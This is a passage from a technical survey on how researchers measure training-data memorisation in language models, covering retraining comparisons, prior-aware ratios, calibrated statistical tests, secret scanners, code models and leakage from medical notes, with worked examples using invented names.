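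In Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, the retrained model still completed about 1% of the strings even after the stricter deletion. Those strings show what a model can complete without training on close copies. When Liu and colleagues filtered out text that shared runs of five tokens with the targets, the new model still completed a list of dates with their weekdays, a series of numbered parts, the alphabet, a repeated phrase in capitals, and a dictionary page in which every phrase repeats the headword.

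One surviving string, a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office, differs from the rest because nobody could work out the dates from the pattern of the list. The model presumably learned them from other texts that give the same facts in different words. The same could happen with personal data. If a council record and a newsletter both report, in different words, that Odalys Wrenfield has moved into a refuge, a model trained without the newsletter may still complete the newsletter's sentence. The sentence would then count as predictable, but only because the model had learned the private fact from the council record.

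A model that "never saw" a string is hard to define. Liu and colleagues constructed training sets that make a model complete a chosen string, even though a checker using any reasonable match length would not find that string in the set. They conclude that matching runs of tokens is an inadequate way to decide what a model has trained on. Cooper and colleagues' view that training on near copies counts is more useful for privacy, because deleting an exact sentence doesn't help a person whose number remains in a slightly different one.

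### The best loss without the string

The result of comparing models trained with and without a string also depends on the point in training at which they are compared. A model trained without the string usually gets better at predicting it for a while, because it is still learning the language and the subject. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that a string counts as memorised only if training on it makes the model predict it better than the model ever could have without it. They call this contextual memorisation.

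They explain the idea with two people who learn a paragraph of German by heart, only one of whom speaks German. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words from the ones before, and so has less to memorise.

Their measure uses loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens and falls as a text becomes easier to predict. They train one model with the string s and one without it, and record both losses after each pass through the data, called an epoch. The contextual score at epoch e is

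(lowest loss without s at any epoch − loss with s at epoch e) / lowest loss without s at any epoch

The score is zero until the loss with the string drops below that lowest value. Their version of counterfactual memorisation uses the same formula, but with the loss without s at epoch e in place of the lowest one. With some invented losses, the two scores develop like this:

| Epoch | Loss with the string | Loss without it | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
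|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Counterfactual memorisation begins at epoch 2, when the model trained on the string already has a lower loss on it than the model that never saw it. But the second model later reaches a loss of 1.0, and the first doesn't get below that until epoch 4. At epoch 5 the second model's loss on the string rises again because it has begun to overfit its training data.

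Contextual memorisation is stricter than counterfactual memorisation because the lowest value on a curve can't be higher than the value at any particular epoch. A loss below the lowest value is therefore also below the current one, so contextual memorisation can never begin earlier or produce a higher score.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures mainly on artificial languages generated from grammar rules, so they could control how often each string occurred and rule out earlier exposure. They trained Mistral-7B on three strings of different frequency. With a fixed loss threshold of 0.2, the most frequent string counted as memorised first, at epoch 6, followed by the others at epochs 10 and 12. The contextual and counterfactual measures reversed this order. A frequent string shares more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it well without training on it, and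 the loss on that string must fall further before it counts as memorised. The reversal did not occur in every language they tested.

If natural text behaves the same way, counting copies and comparing models will often rank strings in opposite orders. The two methods can also show opposite trends. Adding training data increased the number of strings below the fixed threshold but reduced contextual memorisation, because the models had become better at predicting strings they hadn't trained on.

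The measure still needs a new model for every string. To avoid this, Ghosh and colleagues instead use the lowest loss of an unseen string of about the same frequency. This worked well in their artificial languages, but they acknowledge that equally frequent strings can be harder or easier to predict. A sentence about the weather and a line with an ex-directory phone number may each occur once, yet a model could predict far more of the sentence.

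For Pythia, the choice between the two measures probably matters less. Its models were trained on their data only once or about one and a half times, so the loss on unseen text had little time to rise again. The lowest loss of a model trained without the string would then be close to its final loss.

### Borrowing another developer's model

In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues applied their idea to 10,000 random strings from the list Biderman and colleagues released for the deduplicated 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They could not retrain Pythia without each string in turn, so they used as a stand-in OLMo-1B, an open model trained on a different dataset, Dolma.

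OLMo-1B predicted 52.39% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia in 38.52% of cases. The printed examples include consecutive dates, tables of hexadecimal codes, numbered function arguments and a phrase in capitals repeated throughout the string. OLMo's accuracy on these was at or near 100%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that most such strings are predictable and contain no private data, and that counts of reproduced text overstate privacy risks.

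For dates and hexadecimal tables, this is convincing. Other examples suggest that OLMo-1B is a poor stand-in for a model that never trained on the string. One is a passage from the Bible. Another contains a checksum for widely used web software, a long, random-looking code that can't be predicted from a pattern. OLMo-1B reproduced it perfectly, so its training data must have contained it. When both models reproduce a text, this can therefore mean that the text is predictable or that it is common on the web.

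Common text is unlikely to be secret, but it can still contain personal data. One of the printed strings is a licence header that begins with a programmer's name and email address, although Ghosh and colleagues say neither kind of string they found contains private details. The address comes at the start, so it was probably in the prompt.

The percentages also support a weaker conclusion than the one in the appendix. Pythia was more accurate than OLMo on the remaining 61.48% of the strings. Ghosh and colleagues treat OLMo's accuracy as an upper limit on what a model can achieve from context alone. If they are right, higher accuracy from Pythia is evidence that it memorised a string, but equal or lower accuracy is not evidence against memorisation.

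### Comparing prompts instead of models

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares the same model's behaviour under different prompts, so it needs no second model. It treats a continuation as memorised if it is likely only after its own prefix, and as common text if it is also fairly likely after random prefixes.

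They call this prior-aware memorisation. A training string with prefix p and continuation s has to pass two thresholds:

P(s|p) > m  and  P(s|p) / P(s) > n

P(s|p) is the probability that the model produces the whole continuation after its own prefix, which a program gets by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. P(s) is the probability of the continuation after a prefix picked at random. Nobody can run every possible prefix, so the researchers estimate it from a sample:

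P(s) ≈ (1/c) × Σ P(s|qᵢ)

Here q₁ to q_c are random prefixes from the training data. They used 5,000 and repeated the procedure five times.

The first threshold, m, excludes strings that the model would hardly ever produce. They set m to 0.01 for four-token continuations, or about once in 100 attempts, and to 0.0001 for 50-token continuations. They set the second threshold, n, separately for each model, as the average ratio for some stock phrases that are easy for models to predict, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

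The probabilities in the next table are invented, and so is the value of one million for n:

| Prefix → continuation | P(s\|p) | P(s) | Ratio | Above n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This year's school play is by → William Shakespeare" | 0.30 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ | No |
| "Anyone who needs a key should ring → Tamsin Orrell" | 0.30 | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹¹ | Yes |
| "item 41, item 42, item 43, → item 44, item 45" | 0.95 | 10⁻¹² | 9.5 × 10¹¹ | Yes |

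The method separates the two names as intended, because the model writes "Shakespeare" after all sorts of prefixes but hardly ever writes "Tamsin Orrell". But the number series gets the highest ratio. The model almost never writes "item 44, item 45" after a random prefix from a novel or a court ruling, so P(s) is tiny, yet the continuation is nearly certain after the series' own prefix. The method therefore classifies the series as memorised, although the model only had to continue the numbering.

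This error follows from how the ratio is defined, so better estimates or a different model wouldn't prevent it. The ratio measures how strongly a continuation depends on its prefix, and a continuation that the model copies or calculates from the prefix depends on it completely. The ratio would be wrong about Odalys Wrenfield's guessable email address for the same reason. Counterfactual memorisation gives the right answer for the series because both models get the same prompt.

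Raising n wouldn't help, because in the table it would exclude Tamsin Orrell before it excluded the series. A researcher could instead remove templates and strongly cued strings first, then apply the ratio to the rest.

The ratio doesn't reliably remove boilerplate either. Even a licence sentence with thousands of copies is unlikely after a random prefix, and Tiwari and colleagues list companies' terms and conditions among the texts that tend to score high. The low-scoring texts include scenes from novels and a passage about appeals from a court ruling. The ratio does improve on leaving out a single document in one respect, because it would still flag Tamsin Orrell's number. Forty newsletters are too few to make the number likely after random prefixes.

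### How far the ratio agrees with retraining

Tiwari and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check their measure against counterfactual memorisation. They chose 50 pairs, each made up of a prefix and the name that followed it. The names ranged from very common to unique. For each pair, they trained a model on the text without that pair but kept the name wherever else it occurred. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71.

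That is weaker support than it looks. With 50 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.83. The two measures also share a term, because on a log scale they are

counterfactual = log P(s|p) in the full model − log P(s|p) in the model without the pair

prior-aware = log P(s|p) in the full model − log P(s) in the full model

If the three different terms were unrelated and varied equally, the shared term alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The pairs also included no number series, so the check could not reveal the method's clearest failure. In another check, with over 350 small models, Tiwari and colleagues planted exact copies of invented sentences among garbled versions. The two measures rose together as exact copies replaced garbled ones, but this check didn't test templates either.

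They then applied the ratio to LLaMA and OPT, two families of open models from Meta. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the strings that passed the first threshold failed the second. The failure rate was highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to politicians, celebrities and countries. The researchers also tested 1,000 strings from an extraction contest whose organisers chose strings that occur only once in the Pile. About 40% of those that passed the first threshold failed the second.

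Here, "once" means that the prefix and continuation occur together once. Parts of the continuation, or close versions of it, may occur many times elsewhere, which makes the 40% less surprising. A single-copy string is therefore not necessarily a rare secret. But the result doesn't show that the models would have produced these strings without training on them, because the researchers did not train any LLaMA or OPT model without them.

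These percentages all depend on n, which comes from only seven short phrases for the names and five short passages for the longer strings. For 50-token continuations, only 4 to 29 strings counted as memorised across the values of n tested. With counts that low, the percentage for long strings could change noticeably in another sample.

The scale of the published scores is also unclear. The name of a bay in Michigan has a score of 2.9. If this were the plain ratio and the name had passed the first threshold of 0.01, the model would write the name after at least one in 290 random prefixes, which is hard to believe. The scores for 50-token passages start at 1.48, which would be even harder to believe if they were plain ratios. Perhaps the researchers averaged the ratio over the tokens, but the paper's formula doesn't include that step.

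### Why small values of P(s) are hard to estimate

Tiwari and colleagues prove that their estimate of P(s) has a variance of at most 1/(4c), where c is the number of prefixes. With 5,000 prefixes, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.007. This bound is the same for every string. If the true value of P(s) is 0.2, an error of 0.007 hardly matters, but if it is one in a billion, the same error would be seven million times as large as P(s). The real error is much smaller than the bound in such cases, but it can still be large compared with P(s), which is the denominator of the ratio.

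Suppose that one prefix in a million leads to a certain name with probability 0.5, and the others practically never do. The true P(s) is then 0.0000005. A sample of 5,000 prefixes has a 99.5% chance of missing every prefix that leads to the name, which makes the estimate close to zero and the ratio enormous. If the sample happens to include one, the estimate becomes 0.0001, which is 200 times too high, and the name may look common. The estimate is therefore least reliable for rare names, which matter most for privacy.

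### Calibrating against strings from after training

A researcher can measure how likely unseen strings of the same kind as the string being tested are after their own prompts, instead of how likely the tested string is after other prompts. Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test.

The tester collects N control strings that match the suspicious ones in source, format and length but date from after the training cutoff. The tester then gives every string a score, such as the probability of its continuation. For a suspicious string, the test calculates

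p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, a string counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest control. If three controls score at least as high as the string, its p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, so it counts as memorised. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 50 controls, even a string that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/51, or about 2%, so a 1% test could never flag anything.

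The controls handle the number series if they include other series. A model can continue a new series just as well as an old one, so the threshold rises until the old one no longer stands out. Cooper and colleagues show the same effect in an extreme case, where the prompt asks the model to repeat a given text. The model repeats new texts as often as training texts, so the test can't show that any of them was memorised. They also examined a method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a longer target. It worked for a famous line by an ice hockey player, but also for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff.

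The test can give the wrong answer, however, if the controls are unsuitable. A number series compared with newspaper paragraphs would easily outscore them and be counted as memorised. For email addresses, suitable controls would need the same formats and about the same cue scores as the suspicious addresses. The template rules and the cue score therefore also help to match each string with similar controls.

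Long strings need a much lower probability than short ones to count as memorised. In Cooper and colleagues' test of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, a 10-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to be distinguished from the controls, while a 50-token continuation needed only 0.0000089. After subtracting a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, they counted 1.06% of the short continuations and 2.64% of the long ones as memorised. A simple count of exact matches had suggested that the model memorised many more of the short ones.

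The test limits the average rate of false positives, but passing it doesn't prove that a particular string was memorised. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 1,000 of 100,000 predictable strings will pass by chance. A string that fails may still be memorised.

Cooper and colleagues also separate memorisation from practical risk. They compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, from which they had removed quotations of older works. By this calibrated test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some passages counted as memorised even though a user would need around 10²¹ attempts to see them. Cooper and colleagues suggest reserving "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the test and is also realistic to generate.

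The distinction matters to someone whose details are in the training data, because a memorised phone number does little harm if no one can obtain it. This is less reassuring for open models because anyone can change their weights, as Duan and colleagues did to recover latent strings from Pythia.

### Inserting private text on purpose

With natural text, researchers can't easily tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues solve this by choosing at random which private texts a model trains on, and how often. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The standard model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the perturbed model on the same text with passages inserted.

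The private material consists of artificial biographies, court cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and chats whose speakers have randomly assigned usernames. Each biography has nine attributes, such as a name, a nationality, a birthday and a random identifier. The researchers inserted some passages 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and left others out. To make the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 matching documents from the web text.

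Comparing the perturbed model with the standard model covers every inserted string at once, which takes far less compute than training a new model for each string. The passages inserted zero times provide a second comparison, which is probably better for the biographies. All the biographies follow a template that the perturbed model has learned and the standard model hasn't, so the perturbed model may do better even on a biography it never trained on.

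The attributes also differ in how easily a model can guess them. The researchers chose names to suit each person's nationality, so a model could often infer nationality from the name, but it can't infer a random identifier. The passages left out of training show how often guessing succeeds, and only success above that rate is evidence of memorisation.

When an attacker supplied enough of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens completed the missing details almost perfectly after 16 copies. With the larger training set, the models needed more copies to memorise the same text. Wei and colleagues also tried to tell inserted passages from omitted ones by their loss. For excerpts from little-read books in the largest perturbed model, AUROC was 0.54 with one copy, which means that a single copy left hardly any trace on average. AUROC rose to 0.73 with 16 copies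 and 0.996 with 64.

The final model did not seem to have memorised passages inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more than usual when they were inserted only in the last quarter. This seems to conflict with Duan and colleagues' finding that Pythia didn't gradually forget the strings it had memorised. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds, so the model may have retained some of the early passages in a form that the tests didn't detect.

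The researchers used the chats to test whether a model can leak personal information without reproducing any of the text. They gave the model a username and asked it to choose the matching description of that person from ten options. They found this difficult but possible. A model can thus connect a user with personal traits it inferred from the conversation.

Hubble can't show whether a particular string from the Pile was memorised, because the comparison works only for text that the researchers inserted or held back. Its value is in testing other methods. A measure that can't distinguish a biography inserted 64 times from one never inserted is unlikely to work on natural text, where nobody knows the right answer. The suite took 200,000 hours on A100 GPUs, so few groups could build another.

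### What Pythia could predict before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. The original model can then serve as the comparison, so there is no need to train another one. It has not yet been trained on the new data, so its loss on a string shows how well it could already predict that string. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) used this comparison to study how models come to memorise strings.

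The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and other models on a million sequences from each of six datasets. They then gave the models 50 tokens from a sequence and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 exactly. They discarded every sequence that the original model could already reproduce, since fine-tuning could not have caused the match.

They then sorted the rest by starting loss. A loss below 0.1 per token counts as low. They divided the remaining sequences by how far the loss fell after a single training step on the sequence, compared with others that started from a similar loss. The table gives the share of Pythia-1.4B's memorised sequences that had a low starting loss. Its last two columns show how much the continuations in a category overlap with the Pile, as the median number of times that their eight-token runs occur there:

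| Fine-tuning data | Memorised sequences with a low start | Pile overlap, low start | Pile overlap, high start and slow drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 18% | 97,500 | 114 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 20% | 1,800 | 10 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 23% | 40,800 | 3 |
| PG-19 (books) | 14% | 35,000 | 113 |
| Enron (emails) | 16% | 75,700 | 467 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 6% | 7,200 | 8 |

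Before fine-tuning, Pythia could nearly predict between 6% and 23% of the sequences that seemed to be memorised during fine-tuning. If anything, this understates the role of prediction, because the researchers had discarded the sequences that Pythia could reproduce in full.

Sequences with a low starting loss shared far more text with the Pile, Pythia's original training data, than the others did, which suggests that this ability came from that data. The comparison is especially doubtful for Enron and PG-19 because both are part of the Pile, so Pythia may already have trained on the same emails and books. A low starting loss then shows only that fine-tuning added little, not that the text is a template or contains nothing private.

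A low starting loss limits how much unpredictable information a continuation can contain. An average loss of 0.1 over 50 tokens adds up to 5, and e⁻⁵ is about 1/148, so Pythia gave the whole continuation a probability of about 1 in 148. A random seven-digit phone number has a probability of one in ten million, so it can't be part of such a continuation unless the model had already memorised it or could copy it from the prompt. But a medical result with two equally likely outcomes adds only about 0.7 to the total, so a standard letter from a clinic could easily have a low starting loss even if the model couldn't predict whether the patient's test was positive.

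## Passages that mix boilerplate with private detail: source code and medical notes

A clinic's letter may be standard text apart from one word, such as "positive". If a model reproduces the letter, labelling the whole string boilerplate misses the test result, but labelling it all personal data overstates how much private text the model has memorised. Most sorting methods have this problem because they give each string a single label or score. The problem is worst for source code and medical notes, where private details often appear in the middle of standard text.

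### Licence headers and file hashes

Many source files start with a header like this invented one: "Marrowby Toolkit. Copyright 2019 Ines Calloway, ines.calloway@example.org. You may copy this file provided that this notice stays with every copy." The header is boilerplate, but it contains personal data. The licence helps spread the email address, because anyone who copies the file has to keep the notice.

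The result of a 32-token test depends on where the tester splits such a header. The continuation contains only licence text if the prefix ends just after the address, but it also includes the address if the prefix ends a few tokens earlier.

Ghosh and colleagues print a real header of this kind and see nothing sensitive in it. That is defensible if they mean the programmer chose to publish the address, but the header still contains personal data.

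The random-looking checksum in another of their strings is a hash of a web page's script. When a browser downloads the script, it recalculates the hash and refuses to run the file if the two hashes don't match. Developers have to publish the hash for this check to work, so it appears openly on every page that uses it, even though its characters alone could pass for a secret key.

If a model reproduces the hash, the randomness is evidence that the model memorised it, but not that the string is secret.

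### How credential detectors work

Secret scanners are programs that search code for credentials, such as passwords, private encryption keys and API keys (which let one program use another company's service). They mainly check format and randomness.

Some credentials have a recognisable format. Amazon access keys may start with "AKIA", and private encryption keys follow a standard marker line (*Argus*, 2025). Most passwords have no such format, so many scanners also use entropy to measure how random a string is. Entropy is higher when the characters are more varied.

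A hexadecimal key uses only 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character. The placeholder "ReplaceThisWithYourKey" scores 4.06, higher than any hexadecimal key, because entropy doesn't measure whether the letters spell words. A scanner could use a lower threshold for hexadecimal strings, but it would then flag more hashes.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine scanners on 818 code repositories with known secrets. GitHub's own scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but found only 36% of the different secrets. Gitleaks found 88%, with a precision of 46%. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%. Their false alarms included dummy keys in the correct format, key markers with no key after them, and hashes that identify versions of code.

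Newer studies report similar errors. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on web applications. The scanners flagged build hashes, and one returned the identifiers of form fields. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), a scanner raised ten alerts in 292,527 lines of code from four projects, all of them false. Nine came from documentation templates and example passwords. The last was a constant that lists the characters allowed in web addresses. Because each character in such a list occurs once, the list has the highest possible entropy for its length.

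Machine learning doesn't solve the problem if the training labels contain the same mistake. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) trained a classifier on 50,000 realistic keys and 50,000 placeholders, and the classifier labelled more than 99% of similar test strings correctly. But all the strings were synthetic, and those labelled as real keys include some that resemble hashes, so the classifier would probably label a public file hash as a real key.

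The surrounding code is often more informative than the string itself. A random string after the word "integrity" is probably a file hash, while the same string after "api_key" is probably a credential. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model to read the code around each candidate string. Even then, only the service that issued a key can confirm that it still works.

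Code models also make up credentials, as *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) points out, so a correctly formatted key in a model's output is not evidence of a leak. To confirm a leak, a researcher needs to find the same key in the training data.

Repetition makes even random strings easier to memorise. *PrivCode* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted personal details in a code model's training data. The model leaked no IP addresses after five repetitions, but an average of 26.25 after ten. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) warns that models may memorise random keys that recur across repositories. Public file hashes probably recur far more often than private keys, so they may make up most of the random strings a model reproduces.

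### What code models reproduce

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to sort memorised code by content in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*. They studied CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Python files. They generated 20,000 unprompted outputs of up to 512 tokens and found 40,125 different passages of at least six lines that matched the training data exactly.

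The researchers sorted a random sample of 381 passages by hand. They repeated this for other ways of generating text, including one that used the first line of a function as the prompt. A passage could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. These are the main types:

| Type of content | No prompt | Start of a function as prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and copyright text | 216 (57%) | 222 (58%) |
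| Import statements, which load other code | 129 (34%) | 112 (29%) |
| Method definitions | 39 (10%) | 41 (11%) |
| Configuration | 38 (10%) | 52 (14%) |
| Usage instructions | 31 (8%) | 43 (11%) |
| Descriptions of functions | 30 (8%) | 50 (13%) |
| Method calls | 25 (7%) | 60 (16%) |
| Error handling | 9 (2%) | 32 (8%) |

The shares depend on how the researchers generated the text, so no single percentage describes what the model has memorised. When they sampled the first few tokens more randomly, licence text rose to 76% of the sample. When they used frequently reproduced passages as prompts, it fell to 39%, because the model had already got past the licence at the top of the file.

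None of the labels covers personal data or credentials. The researchers looked for these separately by running the detect-secrets scanner over the 20,000 outputs. After removing local IP addresses and emails containing "example", they found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that also occurred in the training data. They don't report which types of passage contained these items. Many of the email addresses were probably in licence headers. If so, the largest group of boilerplate was also a major source of personal data.

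Yang and colleagues' example of a memorised private key also shows how much context matters. The key appears in an automated test for Bitcoin software, so it is probably a dummy that protects no money, although they warn that it might expose financial accounts.

They also tried to rank outputs so that memorised program code would come before licences. For each output, they divided the logarithm of its perplexity under CodeParrot by the logarithm of its perplexity under a smaller model trained on the same data. Suppose the logarithms are 0.05 and 0.06 for a licence, and 0.10 and 0.80 for an unusual function. The ratios are then 0.83 and 0.125, and the function ranks higher because only the larger model predicts it well. The method worked as intended, but it would rank a programmer's email address low if both models had memorised the licence header that contains it.

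### Which types of code are memorised most

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, measured memorisation separately for each type of code. They fine-tuned six code models on 25 repositories created after the newest of these models was released. They then tested 3,000 passages, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Each model had five attempts at each passage, and the researchers left out any passage that the original model could already reproduce.

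They counted near matches as well as exact ones. Two pieces of code were a near match if they scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, which compares their wording, grammatical structure and data flow. This catches a function that the model has copied with different variable names.

Licences had by far the highest memorisation rate, but they made up only 0.7% of the passages, or about 21 of the 3,000, so their rate is less certain than the rates for larger groups. Frequent and easily compressed passages were also more likely to be memorised, which agrees with Duan and colleagues' findings on Pythia.

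The models mostly reproduced control flow, such as loops and "if" statements, with small changes. Catal and colleagues give a figure of 25.2% for memorised control flow, but the same number appears earlier in the paper as control flow's share of the code passages tested. It seems to describe the test set rather than a memorisation rate.

The researchers also trained versions of the models with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training passage can affect the model and adds random noise. With their weakest privacy setting, memorisation fell by about 70% for licences, almost 100% for import statements and 20% for control flow. The small drop for control flow suggests that the models could produce much of it from general patterns. The models may instead have learned the remaining licences from repeated copies, which is still possible because the method protects each passage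 separately.

The study assigns each passage only one type, so a licence passage with an email address counts only as a licence. The study therefore can't show whether the models memorised the address as readily as the legal text around it. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the labels and agreed on 85%. Most disagreements were about tests and documentation.

### Scoring only the sensitive part

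Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, separated sensitive details from the code around them. They ran detect-secrets over 5.3 million Python files and found that about 18% contained an email address, IP address, key or similar item. They then measured how well two small code models predicted those items, without scoring the rest of the file.

Their measure, memorisation accuracy, is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the true tokens before each one. They counted an item as memorised if its score was above the model's average on code outside its training data, which was 45.57% for CodeParrot-small and 48.79% for CodeGen-350M-Mono. By this standard, the models had memorised sensitive details from about 7% of all the training files.

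The threshold makes the 7% hard to interpret. Suppose Ines Calloway's ten-token email address appears just after her name. A model might predict six of the tokens from her name and a common domain. That score of 60% would count as memorisation even if the model had never been trained on the address.

The control text was also a poor match for the items tested. It was general code, not unseen email addresses and keys, and it was in programming languages the models had not been trained on. This probably lowered the averages. If scores are spread fairly evenly around an average, about half of all unseen passages will also score above it. The 7% therefore includes an unknown number of details the models could partly guess.

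Chu and colleagues next tried to make five models forget sensitive details. For each model, they used a stricter selection than before and collected 10,000 files that contained highly memorised details, such as those with a score of at least 90%. The usual method of forgetting reverses training on the whole file, which makes every token less likely. Their method, CodeEraser, reverses training only on the sensitive tokens and continues normal training on the code around them.

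On the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeEraser reduced the memorisation scores by 93.89% and preserved 99.99% of the model's performance on a programming test. Reversing training on whole files preserved only 71.44%, or 85.83% when the method also used ordinary code to protect the model's abilities. Marking the exact tokens is therefore worthwhile for a developer who wants to remove an email address without damaging the model's knowledge of the surrounding code.

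### Learned or memorised code

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, damaged prompts to find out whether eight code models had memorised their answers on 19 benchmarks. They made increasingly large changes to each prompt, all small enough for a person to ignore, and collected three answers at each level. A prompt's sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance from one level to the next.

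Suppose a model scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.30 as the damage increases. Its sensitivity is the largest drop between consecutive scores, 0.55. Another model that scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 has a sensitivity of 0.20, although its total loss is almost the same. The researchers expect memorised answers to fail suddenly and learned skills to decline gradually.

Sensitivity reached 0.8 for the StarCoder model on one set of programming problems but stayed below 0.3 on code summarisation tasks. It was also low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that many researchers suspect are in models' training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general skills from these benchmarks instead of memorising them.

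They acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the changed problem. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. A model trained on thousands of slightly different copies of a licence header might reproduce it from almost any damaged version of the prompt. It would then appear to have learned the header as a skill, even though the author's email address in it is a memorised fact.

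### Separating standard text from clinical detail

The most thorough study of mixed passages is *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 medical notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained the patients' names. The researchers included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, because they wanted to study the people whom a leak could harm most.

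The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note of up to 1,000 tokens. The least informative prompt gave the patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. Others added a name or a list of medicines. Another gave the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor's name and practice location, all of which someone could find in an appointment reminder. The most informative prompts also included parts of the latest note.

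The researchers then identified and sorted the copied text as follows:

1. They looked for runs of 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's training notes.
2. They merged overlapping runs into longer regions. If tokens 101 to 130 and tokens 102 to 131 both matched, tokens 101 to 131 became one region.
3. They traced each region to its source. If no single note contained the whole region, they split it into pieces that did match individual notes.
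4. They divided the regions by section of the note, using a list of 73 headings.
5. Within each section, they used fixed patterns to mark standard text, such as headings, "see" references, lists of symptoms after "negative for", and lines about when someone last reviewed the record. They treated the remaining tokens as potentially revealing.
6. They searched the notes of every patient in the training data for each region, to see whether it was unique to one person.

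This gives each token its own label, so one region can contain both standard and revealing text. The researchers read 100 spans of each kind to check the labels, which were correct for all the standard spans and 94 of the revealing ones.

When the prompt contained visit details, 95.9% of the generated notes included at least one copied region. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's earlier notes, although the prompt described only the latest visit. But 36% of the copied tokens were standard text. In the review of systems, where doctors list symptoms for each part of the body, the figure was about 87.5%. The history of the present illness, where the doctor describes the patient's problem, was mostly revealing text.

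Of the copied regions, 45.0% occurred in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A count of exact matches would therefore exaggerate how much the model had memorised about individuals.

Repetition within one patient's record, by contrast, increases the privacy risk. Doctors often copy text from an old note into a new one, which gives the model more chances to memorise it. Of the regions the model copied that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% occurred in several of that patient's notes.

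### Shared text can still reveal something

Text that occurs in many patients' notes can still be harmful. Ronaghi and colleagues give examples of revealing text that several patients share, including short statements of a diagnosis. If a prompt names Odalys Wrenfield and the model answers with a standard sentence about HIV treatment, the answer connects her to that treatment, and that connection is private even though 45 other patients have the same sentence in their notes.

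The fixed patterns can also misjudge what a reader would learn. In the table below, all the text and patient numbers are invented, and the labels follow from the published patterns:

| Text in the generated note | Label | Patients with the same text | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Respiratory: negative for cough and wheezing" | Standard | 6,000 | Very little |
| "Last reviewed 04/03/2026 by Dr Calloway" | Standard | 1 | When the patient's record was reviewed, and by whom |
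| "Here to discuss her HIV treatment" | Revealing | 46 | A diagnosis |
| "Moved into the refuge in May" | Revealing | 1 | Where the patient lives |
| "Drink plenty of water and rest" | Revealing | 2,000 | Very little |

If Dr Calloway works only at an addiction clinic, the line about the review is sensitive even though it follows a fixed pattern. The advice about water is harmless, but it counts as potentially revealing because it matches none of the patterns. The hand check found no errors among the standard spans, but the reviewer was deciding whether they were templates, and a template can still contain a private date or name.

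### Diagnoses without exact copying

The researchers also checked whether the generated notes revealed any of the six diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. They removed medicines for the condition from the prompts. When a prompt included part of a note, they left out patients whose excerpt mentioned the diagnosis. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each generated note attributed the diagnosis to the patient, in any wording.

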